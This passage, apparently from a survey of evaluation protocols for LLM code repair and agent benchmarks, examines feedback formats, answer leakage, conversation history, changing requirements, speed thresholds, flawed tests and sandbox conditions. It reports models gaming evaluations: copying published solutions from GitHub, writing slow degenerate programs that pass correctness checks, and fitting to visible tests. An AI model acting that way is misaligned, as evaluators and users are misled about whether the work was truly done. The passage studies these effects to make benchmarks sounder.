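The Java test results also contained less information than the Python ones, because Lalonde and colleagues had converted the original checks into assertions that a condition is true. When such an assertion fails without a custom message, the output does not include the expected and actual values. The model therefore received little more than a pass-or-fail verdict, which could explain why test feedback was no better than the verdict alone. Results with test feedback are hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports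 what the feedback contained.

### Typed and raw feedback

A model can receive the same information as a sentence or as a record with named fields. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) studied the effect of this form separately from that of content. They used 50 small text games in which a model submits a plan of up to four commands, such as going east and taking an object. If a command is impossible, the software rejects the plan and the model can try again, with at most four calls in total.

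In one game the model planned to open a chest that was already open. Raw feedback consisted of a message that the command was not allowed at that point. A second version gave the position of the command and repeated it. The two fullest versions added a list of up to 12 commands that were allowed there, once in prose and once as a typed record, meaning one with a label for the kind of failure and named fields. The number of games won was:

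| Feedback | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Typed record with location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| The same content as a typed record | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The list of alternatives accounts for most of the gain. The typed record led to almost no more wins than prose with the same content, though it required slightly fewer calls. More attempts helped little without new information. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four with raw feedback whether it had four, six or eight calls. With typed feedback, it won 11 games with four or six calls and 12 with eight.

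These results apply only partly to program repair. In a small game, a list of 12 allowed commands may well include the winning one, and in the example the model took its next move from the list. A program test can rarely list the valid corrections. The nearest equivalent may be a compiler that suggests the correct spelling of a misspelled name.

Ray and Goyal also ran 15 HumanEval tasks to find out when feedback cannot help. The model could see the result of one test per task, and they graded its final program on the full set of tests. Qwen's first program passed the visible test on all 15 tasks, so the loop ended before the model received any feedback. One of the programs failed a hidden test. Rewording the feedback could not have fixed it, because the visible test had missed the fault. In a benchmark with weak visible tests, scores may differ little between feedback settings simply because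 the models seldom received feedback.

### CUDABeaver's levels

Li and colleagues compared five levels of feedback in CUDABeaver:

| Fixer | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L3* | Swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31.0% | 30.5% | 41.3% | 29.1% | 43.7% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 16.9% | 18.3% | 24.4% | 23.0% | 25.8% | 8.9 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 14.6% | 14.1% | 23.9% | 18.8% | 20.7% | 9.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 18.3% | 16.4% | 19.7% | 21.6% | 22.1% | 5.7 |
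| Qwen3.6-27B | 9.9% | 9.9% | 13.1% | 19.2% | 15.0% | 9.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | 11.7% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 16.9% | 14.1% | 5.2 |

L0 gives the fixer no feedback on its own attempts, though every input still includes the original broken program and its error log. L3, the default, uses a template for each type of error. If a program does not compile, the template contains the first lines of the compiler's error output. If the results are wrong, it gives the size of the input, the permitted and actual errors, and a few mismatched values. L3* passes on the raw error text without these templates. L4 needs measurements from a profiler, a tool that records how a program uses the GPU, and has no published scores. The paper does not define L1 or L2.

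The clearest improvement was from L1 to L2, where all six fixers gained between 2.8 and 10.8 points. L1 scores barely differed from L0 scores. Whatever L2 adds seems to help, but the paper doesn't define L1 or L2, so readers can't tell what it is.

GPT-5.4 solved 62 tasks with the templates and 93 with the raw error text, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. The presentation of the same log therefore had a large effect on this model. Wording may not be the whole cause, because the templates also shorten the log and may have removed details that GPT-5.4 could use. Qwen3.6-27B and GLM-4.7 scored 4.2 and 2.8 points higher with the templates, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

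The paper defines swing as a fixer's best score minus its lowest, but the range in its text, 3.8 to 12.7 points, uses the score at L0 instead of the lowest. Some fixers scored lowest at L1 or L3, so the table yields 5.2 to 14.6 points under the paper's definition. The L3 score for GLM-4.7 is also doubtful, because the table gives 16.9 percent but the paper reports 12.7 percent elsewhere under the same default protocol. With the lower figure, GLM-4.7's swing would be 3.8 points and its best level would be L2.

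The feedback level also changes how repair compares with independent attempts. With the default templates, GPT-5.4 scores 5.6 points lower with repair than with independent attempts, but with the raw error text it would score 9.0 points higher. Kimi would likewise go from 2.3 points lower to 2.8 points higher at L2. The difference in temperature still complicates these comparisons, but when repair appears not to suit a model, the cause may be the error messages it received.

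### When feedback gives away the answer

Feedback leaks the answer when it contains information that the model was supposed to work out for itself. How much information is too much depends on the task. On a multiple-choice question with four options, "wrong" is enough, because a model that rules out each failed option will be right by the fourth attempt. On a mathematics question with one numerical answer, showing the expected output gives away the whole solution. Feedback is less likely to give away a working program, because the program must also handle inputs that weren't in the feedback.

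This protection disappears if the evaluator shows the model the results of the grading tests. The model can then write a program that handles only those inputs, as in the duration example. Olausson and colleagues, CUDABeaver and ConvCodeWorld's all-tests setting all use the full set of tests for both feedback and grading. The risk is smaller in CUDABeaver, because seeing a few mismatched values from a large array does little to help a model fake the rest.

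GPT-4's score in ConvCodeWorld rose from 60.3 to 70.5 percent when the model received the results of all tests instead of only the first three. The additional results may have exposed real faults, or they may have revealed the outputs that the program had to reproduce. The experiment cannot show which, because the same tests graded the final program. Grading with separate tests that no model sees could distinguish between the two.

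An adviser that has seen the reference solution is a less obvious source of leakage. FeedbackEval measures this most directly, because the same model wrote the advice with and without access to the solution. Access raised the average repair rate from 48.8 to 62.9 percent. Those 14 points come from what the adviser knew, but they count toward the repairing model's score.

Han and colleagues checked for such leakage in ConvCodeWorld in two ways. First, they gave models either the expert's advice or the reference code itself and allowed one revision:

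| Help before the revision | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 50.8% |
| Expert advice | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| Reference code | 97.9% | 79.7% |

They conclude from the gap between the last two rows that the advice is unlikely to be a copy of the solution. That is reasonable, but advice can convey the decisive idea without copying any code. By this measure, the advice helped GPT-4 almost half as much as the solution did, and GPT-4o about three fifths as much.

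In the second check, Han and colleagues counted how often the advice mentioned the "ground truth code", the name for the solution in the adviser's instructions. GPT-4o's advice did so in 2.5 percent of cases and GPT-4's in 51.1 percent, which was one reason they chose GPT-4o as the adviser. This check detects advice that refers to the solution openly but misses advice that paraphrases it. The sample advice they gave GPT-4o as an example to follow is for a program that sorts a list in the wrong order. The reference solution is a single call to Python's built-in sorting function, and the sample advice recommends using that function.

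### Whether rich feedback is realistic

Programmers normally have a compiler and some tests, and many have colleagues who review their work. A benchmark that allows one attempt without feedback can therefore underrate a model that people will use with these aids. Han and colleagues intend their simulated expert to represent a programmer who leaves simple tasks to a model and checks the results. The simulated comments for CodeLlama-7B, which needed the most, cost $215, and they estimate that human comments would have cost about $14,800. Two raters judged 55 percent of the simulated comments helpful, compared with 35 percent of real users' comments. They found 25 percent of the simulated comments and 30 percent of the real ones typical of a human expert.

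This argument is weakened by its reliance on a reference solution, because someone who already has a correct program doesn't need a model to repair a broken one. A real reviewer usually knows what the program should do but hasn't seen the finished code, and so falls somewhere between FeedbackEval's two advisers. In Olausson and colleagues' study, participants gave very useful advice without writing the repair, but they were explaining faults in solutions to short puzzles, not in large projects.

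When a model gives the advice, benchmark scores also depend on which model it is. After one revision, GPT-4 solved 67.1 percent of ConvCodeWorld's tasks with advice from GPT-4o but 62.9 percent with advice from GPT-4 Turbo. If a company withdraws the advising model, later evaluators cannot reproduce the scores exactly. Lalonde and colleagues had this problem with a model they were testing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic deprecated during their study.

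Test output is easier to defend than expert advice if the evaluator returns results only from visible tests and grades with hidden ones. Programmers' tools give them the same kind of information, and it doesn't depend on a second model. Expert advice is still useful for testing whether a model can fix a fault that someone else has diagnosed. An evaluator who uses it should also publish the model's score with the same number of attempts but only pass/fail feedback, so readers can see how much the advice contributed.

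## How much of the conversation the model keeps

Feedback can help a model only while it is in the model's input. A language model has no memory of earlier calls, so the software that runs a benchmark must resend whatever part of the conversation the model should see. Evaluators can resend the whole conversation or only the latest rounds, and this choice can change a score even when the feedback and the number of attempts stay the same.

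### Three meanings of conversation depth

"Conversation depth" can mean three things. It can mean the number of turns allowed, which limits how often the model may act. It can mean history depth, which is the number of earlier rounds of attempt and feedback that stay in the input. It can also mean the number of turns over which the user's request arrives or changes. In the duration example, a user might first ask for a function that returns minutes, then add that an empty text should give 0, and finally ask for seconds instead.

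The number of turns allowed and the history depth can vary independently. Suppose a model has five attempts to repair a program. The table lists the earlier attempts, each with its feedback, that the model sees under four history depths:

| Attempt | One round kept | Two kept | Three kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
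| 4 | 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Every column allows five attempts, but an evaluator could also keep one round and allow two attempts or twenty. Each of the first two attempts has the same input in every column, and keeping three rounds gives a different input from keeping four only at the fifth attempt.

### Why earlier rounds can help or hurt

A longer history can stop old errors from returning. In the duration example, the first version crashed on "45m" and the second returned 2 for "2h". If the model is given only the second version and its error, it has no record of the first crash, so its third version may crash on "45m" again. This explanation is plausible, but CUDABeaver's published results don't test it because they don't include how often old errors came back at each history depth.

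Many of Qwen3.6-27B's and GLM-4.7's loops ended when the model resubmitted a program that had already failed, even though the previous program and its error were in the input. A longer history may therefore not prevent such duplicates.

Keeping earlier rounds in the conversation can hurt performance by anchoring the model on a bad approach. Verma's tests with small models support this explanation, but they compared prompts with and without a failed program, not prompts with one earlier round and prompts with four.

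Long inputs may also reduce performance, whatever they contain. The company Chroma reported, as quoted on the web page *long context*, that 18 models became less reliable as their inputs grew. But in Gu and colleagues' test, irrelevant code in the prompt barely affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a history of a few short programs, anchoring is therefore a better supported explanation for lower scores than length.

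### CUDABeaver's history results

Li and colleagues compared four history depths, with the other protocol choices at their defaults:

| Fixer | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds (default) | Swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.3% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 29.1% | 4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 27.7% | 21.6% | 19.2% | 21.6% | 8.5 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 24.4% | 21.6% | 26.3% | 18.8% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 19.7% | 23.9% | 23.9% | 23.0% | 4.2 |
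| Qwen3.6-27B | 18.3% | 16.0% | 15.5% | 19.2% | 3.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.9% | 16.4% | 16.4% | 12.7% | 4.2 |

No depth was best for every fixer. GPT-5.4, Gemma and GLM-4.7 scored highest with one earlier round, while Qwen3.6-27B scored highest with four. The default depth was best for only one of the six fixers. The smallest swing is 0.9 points in the paper's text but 3.7 in its table.

Much of this variation could be noise. Chance alone could produce an average gap of almost six points between the highest and lowest of four scores near 22 percent on 213 tasks. Four of the six swings are smaller than that.

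GLM-4.7 has two published default scores, 12.7 percent here and 16.9 percent in the feedback comparison. If they come from separate runs, repeating the protocol changed the score by 4.2 points, as much as changing the history did. One of the tables could also contain an error, because the other five fixers' default scores are identical in both comparisons.

Kimi's results are even harder to attribute to history. It scored 26.3 percent when it kept three rounds and 18.8 percent when it kept four, a difference of 16 tasks, but the two settings give the model the same input until the fifth attempt. Few loops lasted that long, and the fifth attempt did not count toward the score on Kimi's own bugs. In the default run, Kimi solved only about 11 tasks in all its later attempts combined. Most of the gap must come from chance or some other difference between the runs.

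Gemma's advantage with one round is more plausible, because that setting starts to differ from the others at the third attempt. Still, the advantage would require large gains late in the loop. Gemma solved 13 more tasks with one round than with four, but in the default run, all the attempts after its first added only about 15 solved tasks.

The six fixers' average score falls from 23.4 percent with one round of history to 20.7 percent with four. Old attempts may do harm, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and it would shrink to two points if GLM-4.7's default score were replaced with the higher published figure. The results give no reason to assume that the longest history is best.

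### Varying attempts and turns together

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proposes pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent runs solves a problem when each run may interact with its environment for up to T rounds. In the paper's experiments, a round is one search in a small collection of documents, and each run ends with a single answer.

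The measure is estimated by making many runs with the same limit T, counting the successes, and applying the usual pass@k formula. With T = 0, the model must answer without searching, and the measure becomes ordinary pass@k. More runs cannot always replace more rounds. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, a model normally has to search for the film to get the director's name and then search for the director, which it cannot do in a run limited to one search, even if it gets a hundred runs.

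Zhai and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 such "bridge" questions and on 100 comparison questions, which also need two searches but mention both subjects from the start. They made 64 runs per question at each limit. The table gives the percentage solved:

| Questions and runs | No search | 1 search | 2 searches | 3 searches | 5 searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 1 run | 1.5 | 27.7 | 31.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
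| Comparison, 64 runs | 6 | 84 | 82 | 81 | 82 |
| Bridge, 1 run | 1.1 | 30.7 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| Bridge, 64 runs | 3 | 67 | 76 | 76 | 77 |

With 64 runs, a second search raised the score on bridge questions by nine points but did not help on comparison questions. Further searches added almost nothing to either score. The model solved 67 of the 100 bridge questions with only one search, perhaps because it knew or guessed the missing fact.

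In the paper, raising T from two searches to five lowered the score for one run on comparison questions from 31.6 percent to 18.6 percent. Each figure averages 6,400 runs, so chance cannot explain the drop. The model may have kept searching when it already had what it needed. The paper also includes a proof that a larger T can never lower the score, because a run that succeeds with two searches would also succeed if allowed five. The proof assumes that the model behaves the same way under both limits, and the drop contradicts that assumption.

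Zhai and colleagues used the measure to study reinforcement learning. They trained the model on 200 other search questions and compared it with the base model at 64 runs, with up to five searches on the search questions and none on 100 math problems:

| Task type | Base model | Trained model | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
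| Bridge questions | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

The paper calls the gain on comparison questions small and the gain on bridge questions substantial, although the counts are identical. On bridge questions, the base model led with one run and the trained model led from about four, so the pass@k curves crossed in the opposite direction from those for the math problems described earlier. But gaining five questions and losing one is weak evidence that training added new abilities, and a version from slightly earlier in training solved only 78.

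The contrast is stronger with a model trained to imitate expert searches on the same 200 questions, which solved 73 bridge questions. The model trained by reinforcement solved nine bridge questions that the imitating model missed, and missed only one that the imitating model solved.

Every run kept its whole history, so these experiments vary the number of turns allowed but not the history depth.

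### Requests revealed over several turns

In most benchmarks, the first message contains the complete task. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) measured what happens when a user reveals the task gradually, using 600 benchmark instructions split into pieces. One instruction is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for the snowball fight, then adds the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

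GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The model under test could answer at any point. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or no pieces were left, so the model could give several wrong answers and still succeed.

Despite these extra chances, all 15 models did worse than with the original instruction on all six kinds of task, which included code, database queries and math. Their performance fell by 39 percent on average. Little of this loss came from the splitting itself, because models given all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95.1 percent of their original performance. On code, GPT-4.1 scored 96.6 percent with the original instruction, 88.7 percent with the list and 72.6 percent when the pieces arrived one at a time.

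Most of the loss came from inconsistency. Laban and Hayashi ran ten conversations per instruction and used the 90th percentile of the scores as a measure of a model's best performance. This fell by 16 percent on average, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. An evaluator who counts a task as solved if any of ten conversations succeeds would therefore measure a much smaller loss than one who reports the average. With the temperature lowered to 0 for both the model and the simulated user, the gap was still about 30 points.

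Laban and Hayashi suggest that models answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. They also tested whether repeating the request helps. The table gives average scores on four kinds of task, in percent:

| How the request arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces as a list in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
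| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all pieces repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One new piece per turn, with earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and fourth rows. In both, the last message the model receives contains every requirement, but in the fourth row an old conversation precedes it. With that conversation included, GPT-4o-mini scored 17.9 points lower and GPT-4o 14.3 points lower. This is good evidence that old rounds can lower scores even when the model has all the information it needs. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model's wrong answers from that of the other text in the conversation.

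Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33 percent. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the original 39 percent loss is relative to the complete instruction, while The Decoder describes the new loss as relative to the list of pieces. Against the list, the original loss would be about 36 percent.

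Training can remove much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to wait until it has every piece of a request, then answer as it would have if given the complete request at once. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on gradually revealed requests from 44.7 to 71.7 percent. The training used only the model's own answers to complete requests, so its low starting score was partly due to habit rather than a lack of ability.

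### Requirements that change

A user can also ask for changes to a program after the model has written it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, gave six models 542 short Python tasks and then asked for seven changes in a fixed order. The second turn added checks for invalid input, and the third added support for numbers written as text. Later turns added caching, new functions, a class structure, logging and a faster algorithm. The models saw the full conversation at every turn.

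After each turn, Ma and colleagues ran the original tests to measure how much of the first behavior still worked. The table gives the average percentage of tests passed:

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.2 | 79.9 | 75.9 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 84.5 | 75.4 | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7 | 62.8 | 49.5 | 57.9 |
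| DS-R1-Distill-32B | 77.5 | 71.3 | 24.7 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1 | 63.0 | 49.5 | 31.6 |

In 40 to 73 percent of tasks, depending on the model, the solution passed fewer tests at the end of the conversation than at the start. GPT-4o began ahead of DeepSeek-V3 and finished behind it, so a benchmark that stopped after the first turn would have ranked them differently.

Forgetting explains only part of the decline. Ma and colleagues labeled 384 failures by hand and attributed 55.7 percent to conflicts between new code and earlier requirements, compared with 21.1 percent to lost context. In the most common conflict, new checks rejected inputs that the program was supposed to accept. The models already had the full conversation history, so a longer one could not have prevented these conflicts.

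These scores cannot show whether the number of turns caused the decline. The later programs also had to satisfy more requirements, and a model might have made the same mistakes if it had received all the requirements in one message. Laban and Hayashi's experiment controls for this with its list condition. The tests also check only the original behavior, not the requested changes. A model could therefore keep its score by returning its first program unchanged until the sixth turn, which changes how the tests call the program.

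DS-R1-Distill-32B's drop to 24.7 percent at the third turn may be partly due to how its responses were formatted. Its extracted programs grew from 47 to 175 lines on average at that turn, and the software treats an entire response as code if the response contains no marked code block.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark that includes more recent models, gives a simpler example of a changing request. After a user revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a value the user had already replaced. Its earlier replies still contained old prices, which it could confuse with the new one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more reliable. Models scored between 19.6 and 90.0 percent on the group of tasks that includes tracking such changes.

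### Trimmed histories, summaries and fresh starts

Dropping the oldest rounds, as CUDABeaver's shorter settings do, removes outdated attempts but can also remove requirements that still apply. Starting a new conversation avoids losing requirements if the new prompt includes all of them.

In Laban and Hayashi's tests, GPT-4o-mini solved 84.4 percent of tasks when it received the list of all pieces in a new conversation, but only 66.5 percent when the evaluator repeated the pieces at the end of a gradual conversation. If the evaluator sent the list in a new conversation whenever a gradual one failed, the model should therefore solve at least 84.4 percent.

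According to The Decoder, the researchers recommend that users start a new conversation when one goes wrong, ideally after having the model summarize all their requests to carry over. The list of pieces is a best case for such a summary because it omits nothing. A model's own summary could leave out a requirement or preserve a wrong assumption, so the score would also depend on how well the model summarizes.

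Starting again discards more in program repair, where the old conversation also contains test results. *The Debugging Decay Index* proposes clearing the conversation only when further repairs are no longer worthwhile. Ma and colleagues instead tested a partial return to earlier work. When a new version passed fewer tests than the previous turn's, they sent the model its last fully working program and the current request, and allowed one retry. They kept the retry if it passed at least as many tests as the rejected version.

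This raised DeepSeek-V3's final score from 75.8 to 87.9 percent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 31.6 to 47.3 percent. It was the only strategy that helped all six models; repeating the earlier requirements before each turn did not. The gains come partly from giving the model a second attempt and using the grading tests to choose between the two programs. An evaluator would need to test a second attempt without the rollback to find out how much returning to a working program contributed.

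Evaluators can also build restarts into the protocol. *Defects4C* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 248 bugs and 102 security flaws from real C and C++ projects. Its default allows ten attempts, each with up to three turns in which the model sees error messages. That allows up to 30 steps in total, but no conversation contains more than two failed rounds. The same 30 steps could form a single long conversation or 30 independent attempts, and a score from one of these setups is weak evidence of how a model would score in the others.

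GPT-3.5-Turbo repaired 27 of the 248 bugs under the default, while GPT-4 repaired five. Wang and colleagues limited GPT-4 to two attempts because of its cost, so it had at most six steps instead of 30. The counts therefore don't show which model is better at repair.

The results also cannot show whether conversations helped. With a single attempt at temperature 0, GPT-4 repaired 9.0 percent of the faults. In conversations at the same temperature, which began with the same kind of prompt and allowed up to five more steps, it repaired only nine of the 350 faults, or 2.6 percent. Extra steps should not undo a successful repair at the first step, so the two experiments must have differed in something besides the number of turns.

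## What counts as a pass, and the conditions of the test

The protocol choices so far concern how a model arrives at its final answer. Evaluators also decide which answers pass, what computer and network connection the model has, and how long it can work. Some of these conditions are deliberate and others are unnoticed mistakes, but either kind can change a score by ten points or more.

### A speed threshold in CUDABeaver

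In CUDABeaver, a correct repair fails under the default protocol if it runs at less than 0.7 times the speed of the reference program. Every correct program passes if this threshold is set to 0, while a threshold of 1.5 requires a program to run at least 1.5 times as fast as the reference.

The threshold is meant to catch what Li and colleagues call repair by degeneration, in which a model replaces a fast but broken program with a simple, slow one instead of finding the fault. Suppose a GPU program adds a million numbers by dividing them among thousands of parallel threads, and the total is wrong because the threads overwrite each other's sums. A proper repair makes the threads combine their sums in order. If the model instead has one thread add all the numbers, the total is correct, but the program may take a hundred times as long, which defeats the purpose of using a GPU.

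The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at five of the eight thresholds:

| Fixer | 0 | 0.1 | 0.7 (default) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 24.5 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 33.0 | 31.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 8.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 26.5 | 26.0 | 20.0 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24.5 | 23.5 | 20.5 | 16.5 | 9.5 |
| Kimi-k2.6 | 22.0 | 21.0 | 19.5 | 15.0 | 7.0 |
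| GLM-4.7 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| Gap between best and worst | 42.0 | 24.5 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 10.5 |

GPT-5.4's 40-point swing is the largest for any fixer under any of the four protocol choices. Almost half of it comes from raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1. A program that fails at 0.1 takes more than ten times as long as the reference, so about a third of GPT-5.4's correct repairs were that slow. No other fixer lost more than two points at this step.

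GPT-5.4 may have lost some tasks at a threshold of 0.1 because it left slow programs slow, though the more obvious explanation is degeneration, in which it replaces a fast program with a slow one. In 41 tasks the original fault is poor performance, and without a speed requirement a program can pass these tasks while remaining slow. GPT-5.4 received credit for 29 of the 41 at a threshold of 0. It lost 36 tasks in total at 0.1, and the published results do not include how many of them had performance faults.

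The gap between the best and worst fixers shrinks from 42.0 to 10.5 points, partly because all the scores fall toward zero. GPT-5.4 solved 4.1 times as many tasks as MiniMax-M2.7 without a threshold and 3.1 times as many at a threshold of 1.5. Thresholds above 1 also measure something other than repair, because the model must beat the reference program without being asked to.

The sweep appears to cover 200 of the 213 tasks, so its default scores differ slightly from those given earlier. Li and colleagues had results for Gemma on only 168 of the 200, and its published score matches the result of counting the other 32 as failures. If those 32 were excluded, Gemma would have scored 31.5 percent at a threshold of 0, close to Qwen3.6-Plus.

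Timing adds some noise. Li and colleagues ran most programs ten times, and the standard deviation of the timings was usually below 1 percent of the mean, but it exceeded 3 percent for 52 of 196 programs. This noise could change whether a program close to the threshold passes, but it cannot explain losses as large as GPT-5.4's.

### First passes and later passes

Li and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score at a higher threshold does not establish degeneration, because the reference program may be unusually fast or the model's first repairs may already have been slow. They therefore compared the speed of each model's successful first and later attempts. If repeated failure pushes a model toward simpler programs, its later successes should be slower. Overall, about a third of later successes were slower than the reference, with the share ranging from 9.1 to 56.2 percent depending on the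 fixer.

Comparing a model with itself rules out differences in skill between models, but not differences between tasks. The repair loop ends at the first correct program, so first-attempt successes and later successes come from different tasks. The later ones come from tasks that the model found harder, where a fast program may also be harder to write. "Slower than the reference" also covers even a well-optimized program that runs at 95 percent of the reference's speed.

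Repeated runs would allow a better comparison, because a model may solve the same task on its first attempt in one run and on its third in another. The evaluator could then compare the speeds of those two programs.

### When the tests are wrong

CUDABeaver's speed requirement is explicit, but tests can also impose requirements that nobody intended. In SWE-Bench Pro, models change code in real software projects, and hidden tests taken from the project's own solution grade the result. Programmers wrote those tests to check that solution, so the tests may reject others that are equally good.

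One task involved a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The instructions were to use the name of an application's folder if the program could not read the application's name. Two of the tested systems did this and returned "Sample.app". The test accepted only "Sample", because the original programmer had removed ".app" without mentioning it in the instructions. After reviewers added this detail, all five systems they tested solved the task.

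Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, reviewed all 731 public tasks. They repaired 391 and removed 89, which left 642:

| Main defect | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions omit | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the required change | 1 | 33 |
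| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

Some of these defects cause correct programs to fail, while others let incorrect programs pass. In one task, the tests for a new storage layer covered only its error handling, so a version that never stored anything would have passed.

Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, about two thirds of the benchmark, but this does not mean that two thirds of the grades were wrong. For 223 of the repaired tasks, they changed only the grading files, for example to stop running unrelated tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit from July 2026, reports that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. By then, the best models had reached 80.3 percent, so at least a tenth of the tasks must have been broken and still solved, whether through weak tests, good guesses or copied solutions.

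To check a repair, Dan and colleagues gave the revised instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution. They kept the revision only if this engineer's program passed the hidden tests. A model's failure on such a task is much better evidence that it lacks the ability.

Other benchmarks have had similar defects. When Terminal-Bench 2.1 (2026) fixed 28 of the benchmark's 89 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose by about 12 points. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average pass rate on one task rose from 5 to 80 percent because the old tests had rejected valid programs. On another task, the average fell from 53.3 to 36.7 percent because the old tests had accepted wrong results.

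Even with sound tests, a score depends on whether the model could practice on the cases used to grade it. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. On the 21 tasks that allowed the comparison, the models' final work scored 18 points higher on the cases provided during the task than on hidden ones. About one in seven software attempts passed every provided check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

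### Network access and clean grading

SWE-Bench Pro's tasks come from public projects, so the solutions to many of them are online. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published solution on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, the model still passed 237 of those tasks, so about a third of the 351 passes had depended on network access.

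Chance is unlikely to account for much of this loss. Dan and colleagues also describe a separate repair of the same benchmark. Blocking leaks there turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 of its failures into passes. Solutions can also leak through the project histories, as they did in Sun and colleagues' tests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings for this reason.

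The effect of an open network depends on the model and on whether the answer is online. Claude Opus 5, for example, contacted code-hosting sites in only 32 of 642 runs. OWE-Bench excludes tasks that a model could mostly solve by adapting public work. Five models did every task in it with and without web search, and search made no measurable difference. When Cole and colleagues told two models to research earlier work first, the models searched in 79 of 80 runs but scored no higher than without web access.

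SWE-Bench Pro V2 allows a connection only to the server that runs the model. Dan and colleagues also now grade submissions by applying the changes to a fresh copy of the project and running the tests there. The original software ran the tests in the environment where the model had worked, so changes outside the submitted code could affect the grade. A few submissions that had passed in the model's environment failed in the fresh copy because they depended on stand-ins for missing software that the model had created outside its submission.

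### Memory and processing power

In Terminal-Bench, the model works on a computer with limited resources, and version 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment with six resource settings, in which the Claude model, the tasks and the surrounding software stayed the same. The strictest setting stopped a run as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous had no limit. Three of the settings illustrate the pattern:

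| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No significant difference |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but hardly affected the score, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points while the score rose by almost four. Avoided crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of that gain. The rest came from the model solving tasks with methods that need a lot of memory.

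The limit can therefore favor one model's approach over another's. On a statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard software packages and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and stayed within the limit. Both approaches can work with generous resources.

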